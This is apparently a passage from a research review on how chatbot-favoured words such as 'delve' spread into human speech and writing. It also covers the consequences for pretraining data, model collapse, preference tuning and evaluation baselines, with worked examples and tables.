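accommodation = P(reply has the feature | previous message has it) − P(reply has the feature)

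If 30% of users' replies contain a negative word such as "not", but the share rises to 38% after a ChatGPT message that contains one, the score is 0.08. Blevins applied the measure to nine classes of function words and to common nouns, choosing nouns with synonyms where possible. The table gives the average scores for English, with two collections of human conversation for comparison.

| Who is replying | Function words | Nouns |
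|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, to users | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| Users, to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People in everyday dialogues | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| People asking for technical help | 0.022 | 0.104 |
| People giving technical help | 0.020 | 0.103 |

Blevins concludes that people accommodate to ChatGPT about as much as they do to one another, while ChatGPT accommodates far more. The claim about ChatGPT is secure, since its scores were roughly two to four times those of users in all eight languages. The claim about people depends on which human conversations they are compared with. Users' scores almost match those in the everyday dialogues, but these dialogues are written texts, not recordings of spontaneous talk. On function words, users scored about 60% higher than speakers in the technical-help conversations, which are perhaps closer to ordinary chatbot use. Both human collections are in English,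 so the other seven languages have no such comparison.

A shared topic can also raise the scores. In a conversation about a broken printer, both sides will say "printer" whether or not either is accommodating the other. The measure also covers only the next reply, so it can't show whether users keep a word after closing the chat. The picture experiment did test this, but only over a few minutes.

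*Mind the Style* (2026) reports even less accommodation. People who used a chatbot called NAVI did not broadly adopt its style or vocabulary, although their language was associated with NAVI's on a few features, such as emotional words. The task was narrow, and the study compared so many features that some associations could be due to chance. Still, the result suggests that the effect in the picture game may have been large partly because players had to name the same few things repeatedly.

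Models other than ChatGPT also over-accommodate. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had 16 versions of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama continue existing human conversations. The models' replies often stayed closer to the previous speaker's wording than the real human replies did. Tuned models generally did this less than untuned ones, though they repeated names more.

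Because a chatbot tends to repeat a user's words, the user may see less of the model's own vocabulary. A user who writes "examine" is likely to get "examine" back, and so may see "delve" less often than the GPT score implies, since that score comes from a model editing abstracts rather than holding a conversation. When a user and a chatbot end up sounding alike, the chatbot may also have adapted more than the user did.

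*Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) found that human habits can prevail even when a person and a model are both free to change the language they share. Pairs of players learned invented words such as "watopo" for coloured shapes, then used and altered them in a guessing game. When two copies of a Llama model played together, only 62% of the final labels were distinct, compared with 84% for pairs of people. Pairs of one person and one model produced languages closer to the human ones, with shorter and more varied words.

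There were only 15 such mixed pairs, and the researchers updated the model's word list after every exchange so it could adapt to its partner's word choices. A commercial chatbot also adapts within a conversation, but it normally starts the next user's conversation with its old preferences, so each person's influence on it is mostly temporary and every new user encounters the same habits.

### How a word comes to sound like AI

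Accommodation is mostly unconscious, but once people know that a word is typical of chatbots, they can also decide whether to use it. Linguists call it enregisterment when the public comes to recognise a form as typical of a kind of speaker. This happens to a regional accent when outsiders learn to name and imitate it. People now do much the same with "AI-like" writing.

*Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) examines how editors of the English Wikipedia come to share words for the signs of AI-generated text. Editors can tag a page as AI-generated and give a reason, and the study covers 11,882 tags from October 2024 to September 2026, about half of them with reasons. Editors name features and list them on a shared page of signs, and other editors then take their wording from that page. In later months, a growing share of the reasons cited only a shared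 page and named no feature of the text. However, three editors placed about 70% of the tags, so the data largely reflect their judgement.

Morgenstern and colleagues also surveyed 74 high school and university students in Vermont. The students associated AI with neutral, unemotional writing, while the Wikipedia editors associated it with enthusiasm and promotional language. Both groups seem to have been reacting to writing that didn't suit its setting, since an encyclopedia is supposed to be neutral and a message from a friend isn't. If people avoid whatever sounds like AI to them, different communities will probably avoid different things, and the effect on English as a whole could be small.

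A word's reputation can affect people even if it is inaccurate. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) describes how commentators made "delve" a marker of AI-sounding English and attributed ChatGPT's frequent use of it to Nigerian English. In one widely shared LinkedIn post, the writer told readers that they now knew where the word came from. Readers may now suspect that Nigerians who used "delve" long before ChatGPT are using a chatbot.

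Speakers sometimes change their language to avoid sounding like others. Thomason describes a Quechua dialect in Peru whose speakers swapped sounds within words, turning "yawar" into "yawra", apparently to distinguish themselves from speakers of neighbouring dialects. People who stop saying "delve" may have a similar motive, but this case is harder to interpret because the models also stopped using the word.

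### The fall of "delve"

Use of "delve" in arXiv abstracts peaked in the first three months of 2024 and began to fall in April. At CHI, it was back to its 2022 level by 2026. In science and technology podcasts, it peaked around the middle of 2024 and then dropped below the level predicted by Yakura and colleagues' control. In the last six months of recordings, which end in April 2026, it was 15% below the control in science and technology, 11% below in education and 30% below in business. In the sample of all categories, it was 35% below, with a 95% interval from 7% to 57%.

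Geng and Trotta think that writers began to avoid some words after those words were publicly linked to ChatGPT. They analysed the abstracts of about 1.3 million arXiv papers from 2018 to 2024. In March and April 2024, two widely read papers listed words typical of ChatGPT, including "intricate", "meticulous", "pivotal" and "realm". The average frequency of the listed words started to fall almost immediately. "Significant" and "additionally", which Geng and Trotta had identified in a less noticed paper, kept becoming more frequent. Other researchers had attributed the fall to GPT-4o, but OpenAI released it in May, and Geng and Trotta argue that its effect would have appeared later than April.

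The difference between well-known and little-known words is good evidence for avoidance, although "significant" is also so ordinary that readers would hardly suspect it. The argument from timing is weaker, because GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023, already used "delve" much less than GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Models could therefore have begun producing the word less often before April.

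An author may also avoid a word in an abstract just by editing a chatbot's output. When Geng and Trotta asked GPT-4o-mini to revise abstracts without using "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" or "showcasing", those words became less frequent but didn't disappear. An author who gives such an instruction, or deletes "delve" from a chatbot's draft, is still relying on the chatbot, and the word may never have been part of the author's own vocabulary.

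Kosch and colleagues prefer the other explanation, that newer models stopped producing "delve" while authors kept using chatbots. Of the 11 marker words whose use at CHI had more than doubled by 2024, seven had fallen below their earlier level by 2026. But "underscore", another well-known sign of AI writing, rose from 0.12 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.83 in 2024 and 1.23 in 2026. Authors trying to hide their chatbot use should have removed that word too.

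That reasoning is plausible, but Kosch and colleagues did not measure the output of the models that CHI authors used. Authors may also be more alert to "delve", which became something of a joke, than to "underscore". Still, results from successive OpenAI models show that their use of "delve" collapsed. Since models write or edit so much scientific text, this probably explains a large part of the word's decline in papers.

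Seeing "delve" less often in chatbot answers explains the podcasts less well. If that were the only cause, people's use of the word should have moved back towards its old level rather than fallen well below it. GPT-5 uses "delve" roughly 30% less often than human writers do. Someone who got a fifth of their reading from GPT-5 would therefore see the word only about 6% less often than before chatbots existed. Even someone who read nothing else would see it only about 30% less often, but the estimated fall across all podcasts is 35%.

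The sample of all podcasts had also shown no clear rise in "delve". If its speakers had never taken up the word in large numbers, there was little new use to lose when the models changed. A fall below the old level suggests that some people who had always used the word stopped saying it, and its reputation is the most obvious reason. The size of the fall is uncertain because the interval reaches almost to 6% and the control depends on words such as "arc" and "Mars" still indicating, more than three years after ChatGPT's release, how often people would have said "delve".

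"Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed above their controls in science and technology podcasts, even though GPT-5 no longer overuses most of the words that ChatGPT once did. Perhaps people who have adopted a word can keep using it without further exposure. "Meticulous" was on one of the lists from 2024, but podcasters may not have read academic papers about chatbot vocabulary. "Underscore" became clearly less common relative to its control after ChatGPT's release, while its use in CHI papers was multiplying. A word that spreads in papers but not in conversation probably got into the papers through chatbots.

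### What would decide between the two accounts

"Delve" can't show which of the two accounts is right, because it became notorious at about the same time as models stopped using it. The accounts make different predictions only for words that became notorious while models kept using them, or words that models stopped using but that never became notorious.

| Kind of word | If people avoid AI-like words | If people follow what models produce |
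|---|---|---|
| Widely known as AI-like, and models still favour it | Falls | Stays high |
| Not known as AI-like, but new models have dropped it | Stays high | Falls after a delay |

These are Han's second and fourth predictions, applied to the same question. The closest examples so far come from writing. "Underscore" at CHI resembles the first kind of word, and its use has not fallen. The Korean verb meaning "contribute", which became rarer in abstracts after newer models stopped favouring it, may be an example of the second. Both results favour the explanation based on models, but we would expect them if chatbots were writing or editing the text, whatever people's own habits were.

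Telling whether people are avoiding a word or following the models would require evidence from unscripted speech or from writing produced without a chatbot. If a word widely known as a chatbot word became less common there while models still used it often, avoidance would be the better explanation. If a word that had drawn no attention became less common some months after models dropped it, and declined most among the heaviest chatbot users, people would seem to be following the models. Each explanation could hold for different words.

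## Consequences for pretraining text

A developer who collects web pages in 2026 will pick up both model-written text and unaided writing by people whose habits have moved towards a model's. Suppose people used a word 10 times per million words before chatbots and now use it 12 times, while models use it 200 times and wrote a quarter of the collection. The word's overall rate is (0.25 × 200) + (0.75 × 12) = 59 per million. A perfect filter for model-written text would lower the rate to 12, but not to 10, because people wrote the remaining text themselves.

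In this example, model-written text causes nearly all of the increase. Researchers have also studied the effects of model-written text on training far more than the effects of changed human usage.

### Model collapse

Model collapse is the decline that can occur when each generation of models trains on the output of the one before. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known demonstration. The researchers trained OPT-125m, a small Meta model, on a set of Wikipedia articles and had it write continuations of them. They trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated this for nine generations. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 20 to 28 points on the real articles, from a starting value of 34. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits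 with tails of different colours. When the researchers included a random tenth of the original text in every round of training, performance fell only slightly.

As with drift, rare words and facts disappear first, because a finite sample may not contain them.

The harsher version of this experiment assumes that developers discard all earlier data before training each new model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with keeping all the data, training small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Error rose from one generation to the next when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to the existing data.

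They also proved that accumulation limits the total error in a simplified linear model. With replacement, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. With accumulation, round i adds only about 1/i² as much error as the first, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the language experiment doesn't show that human text is especially stabilising. The original stories limited the error because they stayed in the training data unchanged. An archive of old human text could do the same, even if human usage has changed since.

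Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (*Position*, 2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, which explains some of the disagreement about how serious it is. Some researchers count any loss of accuracy as collapse, while others count only error that grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues think unlimited growth is unlikely because developers keep their old data and improve their filters. They do expect models to lose some rare kinds of text, but don't know how much or how quickly.

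### Deliberate use of model-written text

Developers now also add model-written text to pretraining on purpose. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Textbook-style text that a model wrote from scratch did worse, and mixtures containing it showed some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts.

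*It's All Training* (2026) describes models trained entirely on synthetic text derived from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. One with about 600 million parameters beat otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia or educational PDFs by 11 to 17 percentage points. It did badly on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web, which is unsurprising given how few articles its training text was derived from.

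These results are hard to reconcile with a proof, summarised in *Context Collapse* (2026), that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model improving as its training set grows. But that proof concerns simplified models, and the effect evidently depends on the kind of synthetic text developers use. Kang and colleagues tested only one round of training, so their results can't rule out a slow decline over many rounds.

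In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) put two 7-billion-parameter models through ten rounds of training with no fresh human text. Rare variants disappeared before common ones. The match between meaning and sentence structure became more regular at first, rising to 0.47 on their scale by the third round, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. An early improvement is therefore weak evidence that a training loop is safe. Keeping the 70% of passages that scored best on tests of comprehension and coherence prevented the later decline, but keeping a random 70% did not.

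None of these multi-round experiments repeats tuning on human preferences, the step that probably makes models favor words such as "delve". They mostly show what happens when models lose information, and provide little evidence about the effect of each new model adding the same preference again.

Rephrasing can also add a model's preferences to training text much faster than people can by adopting them. If the rephrasing model uses a word ten times as often as people do and supplies a third of the training text, the word's overall rate quadruples. Kang and colleagues measured error mainly on human text from before ChatGPT. A model could do well on that test and still pick up words the rephrasing model overuses.

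### Is human text still an independent anchor?

Yakura and colleagues argue that original human language was supposed to limit model collapse, and that it can no longer do so independently because people now pick up words from models. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, offer a way to examine this argument. They draw an arrow from each data source to every model that learns from it, and natural data sources have only outgoing arrows.

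For linear regression and a broader family of statistical methods, error provably stays under control if every model learns, directly or indirectly, from a stable source. A model with a direct supply of real data can still collapse if it also learns from another model that trains only on its own output.

Because people adopt language from models, new human writing no longer counts as a natural source in this sense, though text from before 2022 still does. Yakura and colleagues are therefore right that new human writing isn't fully independent of models, but this doesn't make model collapse likely while developers keep an archive of the older text.

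The theorem also assumes that all the models are trained to match one fixed distribution. If developers want models to match how people write now, that target can change. Model and human writing could then change together for years while measured error stayed low, and only a comparison with older text would reveal the change.

The uptake known so far is far too small to have much effect on pretraining. Among the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, the typical peak in science and technology podcasts was about 50% above the synthetic control. If each of these words normally occurs 20 times per million words, roughly the rate of "crucial" in the 17 podcasts, a 50% rise in all 36 would add 360 words per million, or about one word in 2,800.

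To matter, uptake would have to reach much more common features, such as how people build sentences or organise an argument, which the podcast studies didn't measure. It would also have to spread well beyond technology podcasts and last longer than the fashion for "delve" did.

### A simple feedback model

A small effect could still grow if it fed back into training. The model below is only an illustration with invented numbers. Let x be the natural logarithm of the ratio of how often people use a word to how often they used it before chatbots. With each generation of models, people move a fraction k of the way towards the current model's usage on this log scale. Tuning adds a bias b, which makes a model use the word more often than its training text does.

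If each model trains only on current human usage, it is always b above people, so

new x = x + kb

If each model trains only on text from before 2022, it stays b above the old human rate, so

new x = x + k(b − x)

In the first case, x rises by kb each generation without limit. In the second, the gap between people and the model shrinks, and x approaches a ceiling of b. The table shows usage as a multiple of the old rate, with k at 0.05 and a tenfold bias, so b = ln 10 ≈ 2.30.

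| Generations | Trained on current usage | Trained on pre-2022 text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 4.4 |
| 40 | 100 | 7.4 |

The two cases are almost the same for the first six generations and would be very hard to tell apart in real data. They differ a great deal later.

Nobody has measured k, but we can estimate it roughly by dividing the log of the factor by which "delve" rose by the word's GPT score of about 4. The 44% rise in science and technology podcasts gives 0.09, and the very uncertain 9% rise across all podcasts gives 0.02. A value of 0.05 is therefore plausible for one unusual word over 18 months, but we have little reason to expect the same value for other words or for grammar.

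Most developers would train on a mixture of old and new text. If half the text is current and tuning multiplies the word's rate in the mixture by ten, the old half has less effect as usage rises. The model ends up using the word about five times as often as people do, and human usage still doubles about every nine generations. Human usage levels off only if current text makes up less than a tenth of the mixture. At 5%, it levels off at 19 times the old rate. Keeping old data limits the random errors that Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied, but it may not stop a bias that every new model reintroduces.

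The assumption that b stays the same is doubtful, because GPT-5 no longer overuses "delve". If the bias disappeared after usage doubled, usage would stay at its new level in the first case, because models would reproduce it. In the second case, models would return to the old rate and slowly bring human usage back down too.

People may also avoid a word that sounds like AI. Suppose avoidance removes a tenth of x in each generation. Usage then levels off at about 3.2 times the old rate when models train on current text, and at 2.2 times when they train on old text. But avoidance affects only features that people notice. They may joke about "delve" without noticing that their sentences have become less deeply nested. Avoidance at this rate is also too weak to explain why "delve" fell below its expected rate in podcasts.

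### Shared, retrained and personalised models

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, reach a different result for retraining. In their mathematical model, each writer has a fixed preferred style and gradually moves towards a mixture of that style and the language model's, with weight λ on the language model's style.

The comparison covers three arrangements: everyone uses the same fixed model, everyone uses the same model while its developer retrains it on what they write, or each person has a model that also learns from that person's writing. Suppose two writers would naturally choose "delve into" over its alternatives 2% and 8% of the time, the model initially uses it 60% of the time, and λ is 0.5. In the personalised case, two-thirds of each model's feedback comes from its user and the rest from both writers together. The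 formulas give these long-run shares.

| Arrangement | First writer (prefers 2%) | Second writer (prefers 8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model, never retrained | 31% | 34% |
| Shared model, retrained | 3.5% | 6.5% |
| Personalised models, retrained | 2.75% | 7.25% |

Retraining eventually removes the model's original bias toward the phrase, because only the writers' preferences have a lasting influence. But it doesn't make the writers differ more. They are three percentage points apart whether or not the shared model is retrained, compared with six points without a model and 4.5 with personalisation.

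In the first case of the feedback model, usage grows without limit because every round of retraining adds a new bias, which Thejaswi and colleagues leave out, and because people in the model have no preference of their own to return to. On the log scale, a fixed preference works like the avoidance brake, except that it applies to every feature, whether or not anyone notices the feature. If people have such preferences, a repeated bias would raise usage to a new level, where it would stay.

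Adults who formed their writing habits before 2022 probably have an earlier style to return to, but someone who learns to write with a chatbot may not. Neither model allows for new generations of writers.

Thejaswi and colleagues also let simulated writers choose how far to conform. Each writer gains by sounding clear and polished but ignores the value other people place on variety, so writers conform more than would be best for the group. This is a reasonable explanation of why a researcher might accept a chatbot's wording without much liking it. But the simulations use ten abstract features and invented settings, so they can't predict how fast English might become more uniform.

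### Date cut-offs

Using only text from before ChatGPT deals with both problems. A page that Common Crawl captured before 30 November 2022 can't contain ChatGPT's output or words that its author learned from ChatGPT. Many pages in a 2026 crawl also predate ChatGPT, so a cut-off by crawl date discards some good text, but it is unlikely to let in text that ChatGPT wrote or influenced.

Shumailov and colleagues warned that developers who had collected web text early would have an advantage. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the leading companies already have this text, so they don't need to do anything special to set it aside. Common Crawl's old snapshots are also public, which helps newcomers.

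The main drawback of training only on older text is that it leaves out real changes in English, along with four years of news and research. For example, Yakura and colleagues found that "prompt" became more common in podcasts after 2022 as people began to talk about using chatbots. A collection drawn mostly from 2020 and 2021 would also contain "pandemic" and "mask" more often than people normally say them.

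A developer could take recent facts from a small set of documents and most of the prose from older text. *It's All Training* is a partial example, since its source material included 130 extra documents on recent events, AI research and the models themselves. However, models then wrote the training text, so this method updates a model's knowledge but also trains it on more model-written prose.

### Provenance records and weighting

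Filters that judge only the quality of the writing are a poor substitute for knowing where a text came from. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports a search of FineWeb for output from Nepenthes, a tool that traps web crawlers in a maze of generated nonsense. The search found one such page among more than 443 million documents. The page described the Red Sox as "largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", and FineWeb's language filter classified it as English with 98.5% confidence. One page does no harm, but if gibberish can pass, fluent chatbot prose will too.

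*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) argues that filtering matters less as computing power grows. Its experiments used web text from before 2023, which probably contained little AI-generated content, so they can't show whether the same holds for web text collected in 2026.

A provenance record would state who wrote a text, when, and with what software. Shumailov and colleagues suggested that companies share such information, since nobody could otherwise track model output at scale. Good records would make it much easier to exclude model-written text and would reveal light edits that detectors miss. They couldn't show that chatbots hadn't affected an author's own habits, but a reliable date and a history of chatbot use would help researchers estimate the effect.

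Without records, developers can give more weight to sources that contain less model-written text. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by how many important sites link to them. In August 2026, an estimated 11.6% of pages on the best-connected sites contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, compared with 27.5% on the least connected. Differences in language, page length and type of web address explain very little of this gap.

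Favouring well-connected sites could therefore halve the share of such pages, but it would also change whose English the model learns. The best-connected group includes WordPress.org, the European Union and Harvard. The least connected includes the sites of small businesses, local clubs and individuals, such as a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. Using fewer of these sites removes some of the rare and local language that model collapse also puts at risk.

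A dated archive is probably most useful as a fixed point of comparison, alongside newer text that keeps the model up to date. Developers could check each new model's word choices against the archive before release and reduce any bias they find. In the feedback model, setting b to zero stops the growth regardless of what text the next model trains on, but doing so requires changing the tuning as well as the pretraining data.

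## Consequences for preference data and evaluation

Before developers can remove the bias that tuning adds, they need to know how people's ratings produce it. When a rater chooses between two answers, the standard method gives each answer a score, called its reward, and assumes that

P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(reward of B − reward of A))

If raters pick the version of an answer with more marker words 52.4% of the time, that version's reward is higher by ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096.

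Tuning makes high-reward answers more likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. In the ideal version of this calculation, the odds that the model writes the version with more marker words rise by a factor of

e^(difference in reward / c)

where c is the strength of the penalty. With c at 0.1, a common setting, the odds rise 2.6-fold. With c at 0.02, they rise about 120-fold. Real training only approximates this formula, but it shows how a preference too slight for any rater to notice can become an obvious habit. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which traces biases in preference models to their training data, also concludes that standard methods magnify small quirks in that data.

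### Tracing overused words to raters

The 52.4% comes from the second of two experiments by Juzek and Ward. In the first, they found no significant preference among raters in India, but the experiment was too small to detect one of this size. Only 607 ratings concerned the relevant abstracts, which gives a standard error of about two percentage points. The prompts also required ChatGPT to use at least three of the listed words in each abstract, even if they didn't fit the study. For example, "surpasses" reads badly in a summary of a study that didn't find one thing surpassing another.

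In their follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) first compared Meta's small Llama 3.2 model before and after tuning. Each version received the first half of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 and continued them. The verb "underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the untuned version's text and 124.9 times in the tuned version's. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4. Of 32 words that earlier researchers had linked to chatbots, 28 were more frequent after tuning. The largest ratios are rough, because the untuned model used "nuanced" only once or twice. "Radar" also rose steeply, because a few of the abstracts were about radar.

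In Juzek and Ward's experiment, the tuned model wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. They discarded any version containing one of the 21 best-known marker words, including "delve", and scored the rest by how heavily each used words that tuning had made more common. They then chose 30 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring version of the same abstract at about the same length. Because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries, they recruited 400 raters from countries such as Nigeria, Kenya and the Philippines, where English is widely used. Of the 4,039 ratings left after exclusions for carelessness, 52.4% favoured the high-scoring version.

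Juzek and Ward report this preference as highly significant (p < 0.01), but their test treats every rating as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, but its published test compares the preference with zero rather than with 50%. The figures from that test imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. This puts the preference 1.5 standard errors above 50% (p ≈ 0.13), so the experiment suggests a small preference but does not establish one.

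The word "nuanced" also conflicts with the theory. Raters chose the high-scoring version 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced" and 54.5% of the time when it didn't. With c at 0.1, a preference of 46.6% should make the wording about a quarter as likely, yet "nuanced" rose more than any other word. Perhaps Llama's original raters liked the word and people have since come to associate it with chatbots. Juzek and Ward noticed the pattern only after collecting the data, so it needs a separate test.

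Preference data may also be only part of the cause. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) tracks bias in the model Olmo 3 through its training stages, using a general measure that isn't based on word counts. Training on example answers roughly doubled the bias, to 35.8%. It then rose to 46.2% after preference tuning and 51.5% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. A comparison of untuned and fully tuned models, like the one with Llama, can't separate the effects of these stages.

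### Raters who use chatbots

Preferences collected in 2026 may differ from those collected in 2022 because raters have a chatbot do the work, because they have grown used to its style and like it, or because they have grown tired of it. Of these three causes, researchers have best measured raters' use of chatbots.

For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones in July and August 2025 and flagged participants who pasted in long answers or admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers, and 83.7% of 49 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together. The samples are small, but a gap that wide is hard to attribute to chance.

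*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides much more direct evidence. It matched the ChatGPT histories that 408 Prolific workers had agreed to share with records of their 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. Although 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT on at least one study, it contributed to only 1% of submissions, with no detectable increase over time. Of the assisted submissions, 64% came from 21 people. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers in July 2026, 11% of those asked directly said they had ever used AI to help with a study.

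The 1% could be too low, because three-quarters of the 408 workers also used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers didn't have. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly. The 8% from the drone survey isn't directly comparable, because it is the share of people in one survey with several open questions.

Raters who supply preference data may use AI even though they only click on an answer. About half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers, and 55% involved attitudes, preferences or evaluations. Prolific's own AI detector checks only open-ended answers.

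The effect on preference data depends heavily on how many raters let a chatbot choose for them. Suppose people have no preference between two versions of a text, while a chatbot picks the one with more marker words 70% of the time. If the chatbot makes 1% of the choices, the version with more marker words wins 50.2% of the time. At 12% it wins 52.4% of the time, the same as in the Llama experiment, and at 84% it wins 67%.

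None of these studies covers the raters AI companies hire. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to their work. It reports a survey of researchers conducted between August 2025 and March 2026. Of 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 58 had done so to evaluate model outputs and 38 to train models. Forty-four had noticed AI-written answers, and six of these researchers had kept them in their data without treating them differently.

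Some developers use a model as the judge after checking that it agrees with human raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that this check depends on the quality of the human ratings. If chatbots supplied some of those ratings, high agreement would partly show that models agree with one another.

### Changing tastes

No study has followed the same raters' taste in words or style over the years since ChatGPT's release, so the evidence that exposure makes people like chatbot prose is indirect. In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025), people who used AI writing tools every day found generated text more comfortable to read than less frequent users did, but people who already liked such text may have used the tools more. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), 81 participants edited AI drafts to match their own style and afterwards said they were more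 likely to use AI for personal writing. This change in intention came after one session and may owe more to convenience than to taste. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a month-long experiment, but it concerns whether people want to talk to an AI, not their taste in prose.

There is also evidence that people mark down writing they think a model produced. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which people rated identical work lower when a label attributed it to AI. Raters of preference data see no such label, but a word like "delve" could lower their ratings in the same way, as it may have done with the raters in India.

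The largest study of changing judgements, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), concerns overall quality. It analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. It used only models that stayed the same between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of votes saying that both answers were bad rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. This share also rose when the same voter, identified by internet address, returned later. The stronger model's share of the remaining decisive votes showed no trend in 2024.

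Chen and colleagues attribute the change to rising standards as better models appeared. The voting records contain no text, so nobody can check whether people had also tired of certain words. The steady ranking doesn't rule this out. Both answers in every pair come from chatbots, so a general change in taste for chatbot style would affect them about equally. If people came to dislike one company's style, its models would lose votes in some pairs where they were stronger and in others where they were weaker, and the average might barely change.

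A change of raters can also look like a change of taste. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compares how two groups of readers chose between passages by expert writers and passages by prompted AI models. For writing quality, the odds of choosing the AI passage were 0.13 among readers with postgraduate training in creative writing and 1.82 among other college-educated readers. A company that replaced one group with the other would get very different preference data, even if no individual's taste had changed.

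### A moving human baseline

Many evaluations compare a model's writing with human writing, so their results depend on when people wrote the comparison text. Suppose people used a group of marker words 20 times per million words in 2022, and a model uses them 200 times per million. On a simple human-likeness score that divides the model's rate by the human rate, the model scores 10, where 1 is a perfect match.

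In 2026, the evaluator collects new text in which the rate is 38. The unchanged model now scores 5.3 and appears almost twice as human-like. People may now use the words nearly twice as often, or their habits may be the same and models may have written 10% of the supposedly human text (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 200 = 38). The second explanation is more likely for an increase this large, because most of the increases in podcasts were modest.

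The table adds a new model that uses the words 100 times per million.

| | Score against 2022 text | Score against 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 10 | 5.3 |
| New model | 5 | 2.6 |

A developer who tested each model against human text from the same period would see the score fall from 10 to 2.6 and report a nearly fourfold improvement, although the model's own rate had only halved. If people instead avoided the words and their rate fell to 13, the unchanged model's score would worsen to about 15.

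Many tests with human-written reference answers give credit when a model's wording overlaps with the reference, so a model that overuses "crucial" will score better once people, or the chatbots they use, put "crucial" in the references. An old sample of human writing makes a detector flag ordinary language change as AI, while a recent sample may contain model-written text and train the detector to classify it as human.

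Test passages can change as well. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models answered reading questions less accurately as human edits made the passages less like earlier versions. A fall in a model's score might therefore reflect the age of the passages.

### Less varied human text

A human baseline can also become less varied. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 880,000 texts in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published the work in 2026. Its best-known result is that model rewriting reduced the variance of writing complexity by 21% to 50%. That range comes from experiments in which three models rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 arXiv abstracts from before ChatGPT, not from the full set of texts.

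In the main results, variance fell significantly in ten of the 12 combinations of model, instruction and type of text. It fell in another, but not significantly, and it rose by 23% when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the arXiv abstracts. Rewriting usually makes texts more alike, but the effect depends on the model and the instruction.

Most of the 880,000 texts belong to a separate study of change over time, which covers Reddit stories, local news and arXiv abstracts from 2018 onwards. After ChatGPT's release, variance started to fall or fell faster in all three. On arXiv it had already been falling. Sourati and colleagues also tested whether the share of texts that a detector attributed to AI helped predict later variance. It did for arXiv and Reddit but not for local news. The Reddit result is fragile because the test estimated about 40 coefficients from 63 months of data. The samples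 also included the texts that the detector flagged, so model-written text could explain the falling variance even if people's own writing didn't change.

Sourati and colleagues had models rewrite texts by people whose age, politics, personality and other traits were known. They trained classifiers to predict these traits from the original texts, then applied them to the rewritten ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the score for age group fell from 0.351 to 0.260, close to the 0.244 expected from guessing. The score for political affiliation fell from 0.664 to 0.591, where guessing would give 0.490. Some of this loss may arise because the classifiers were trained only on original texts, so a classifier trained on rewritten texts might predict the traits better.

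Some links between particular words and traits also weakened. In the original texts, women used more negative emotion words than men, but the difference shrank by nearly two-thirds after rewriting and was no longer significant. The correlation between extraversion and pronouns also lost its significance, but it barely changed, going from 0.064 to 0.055.

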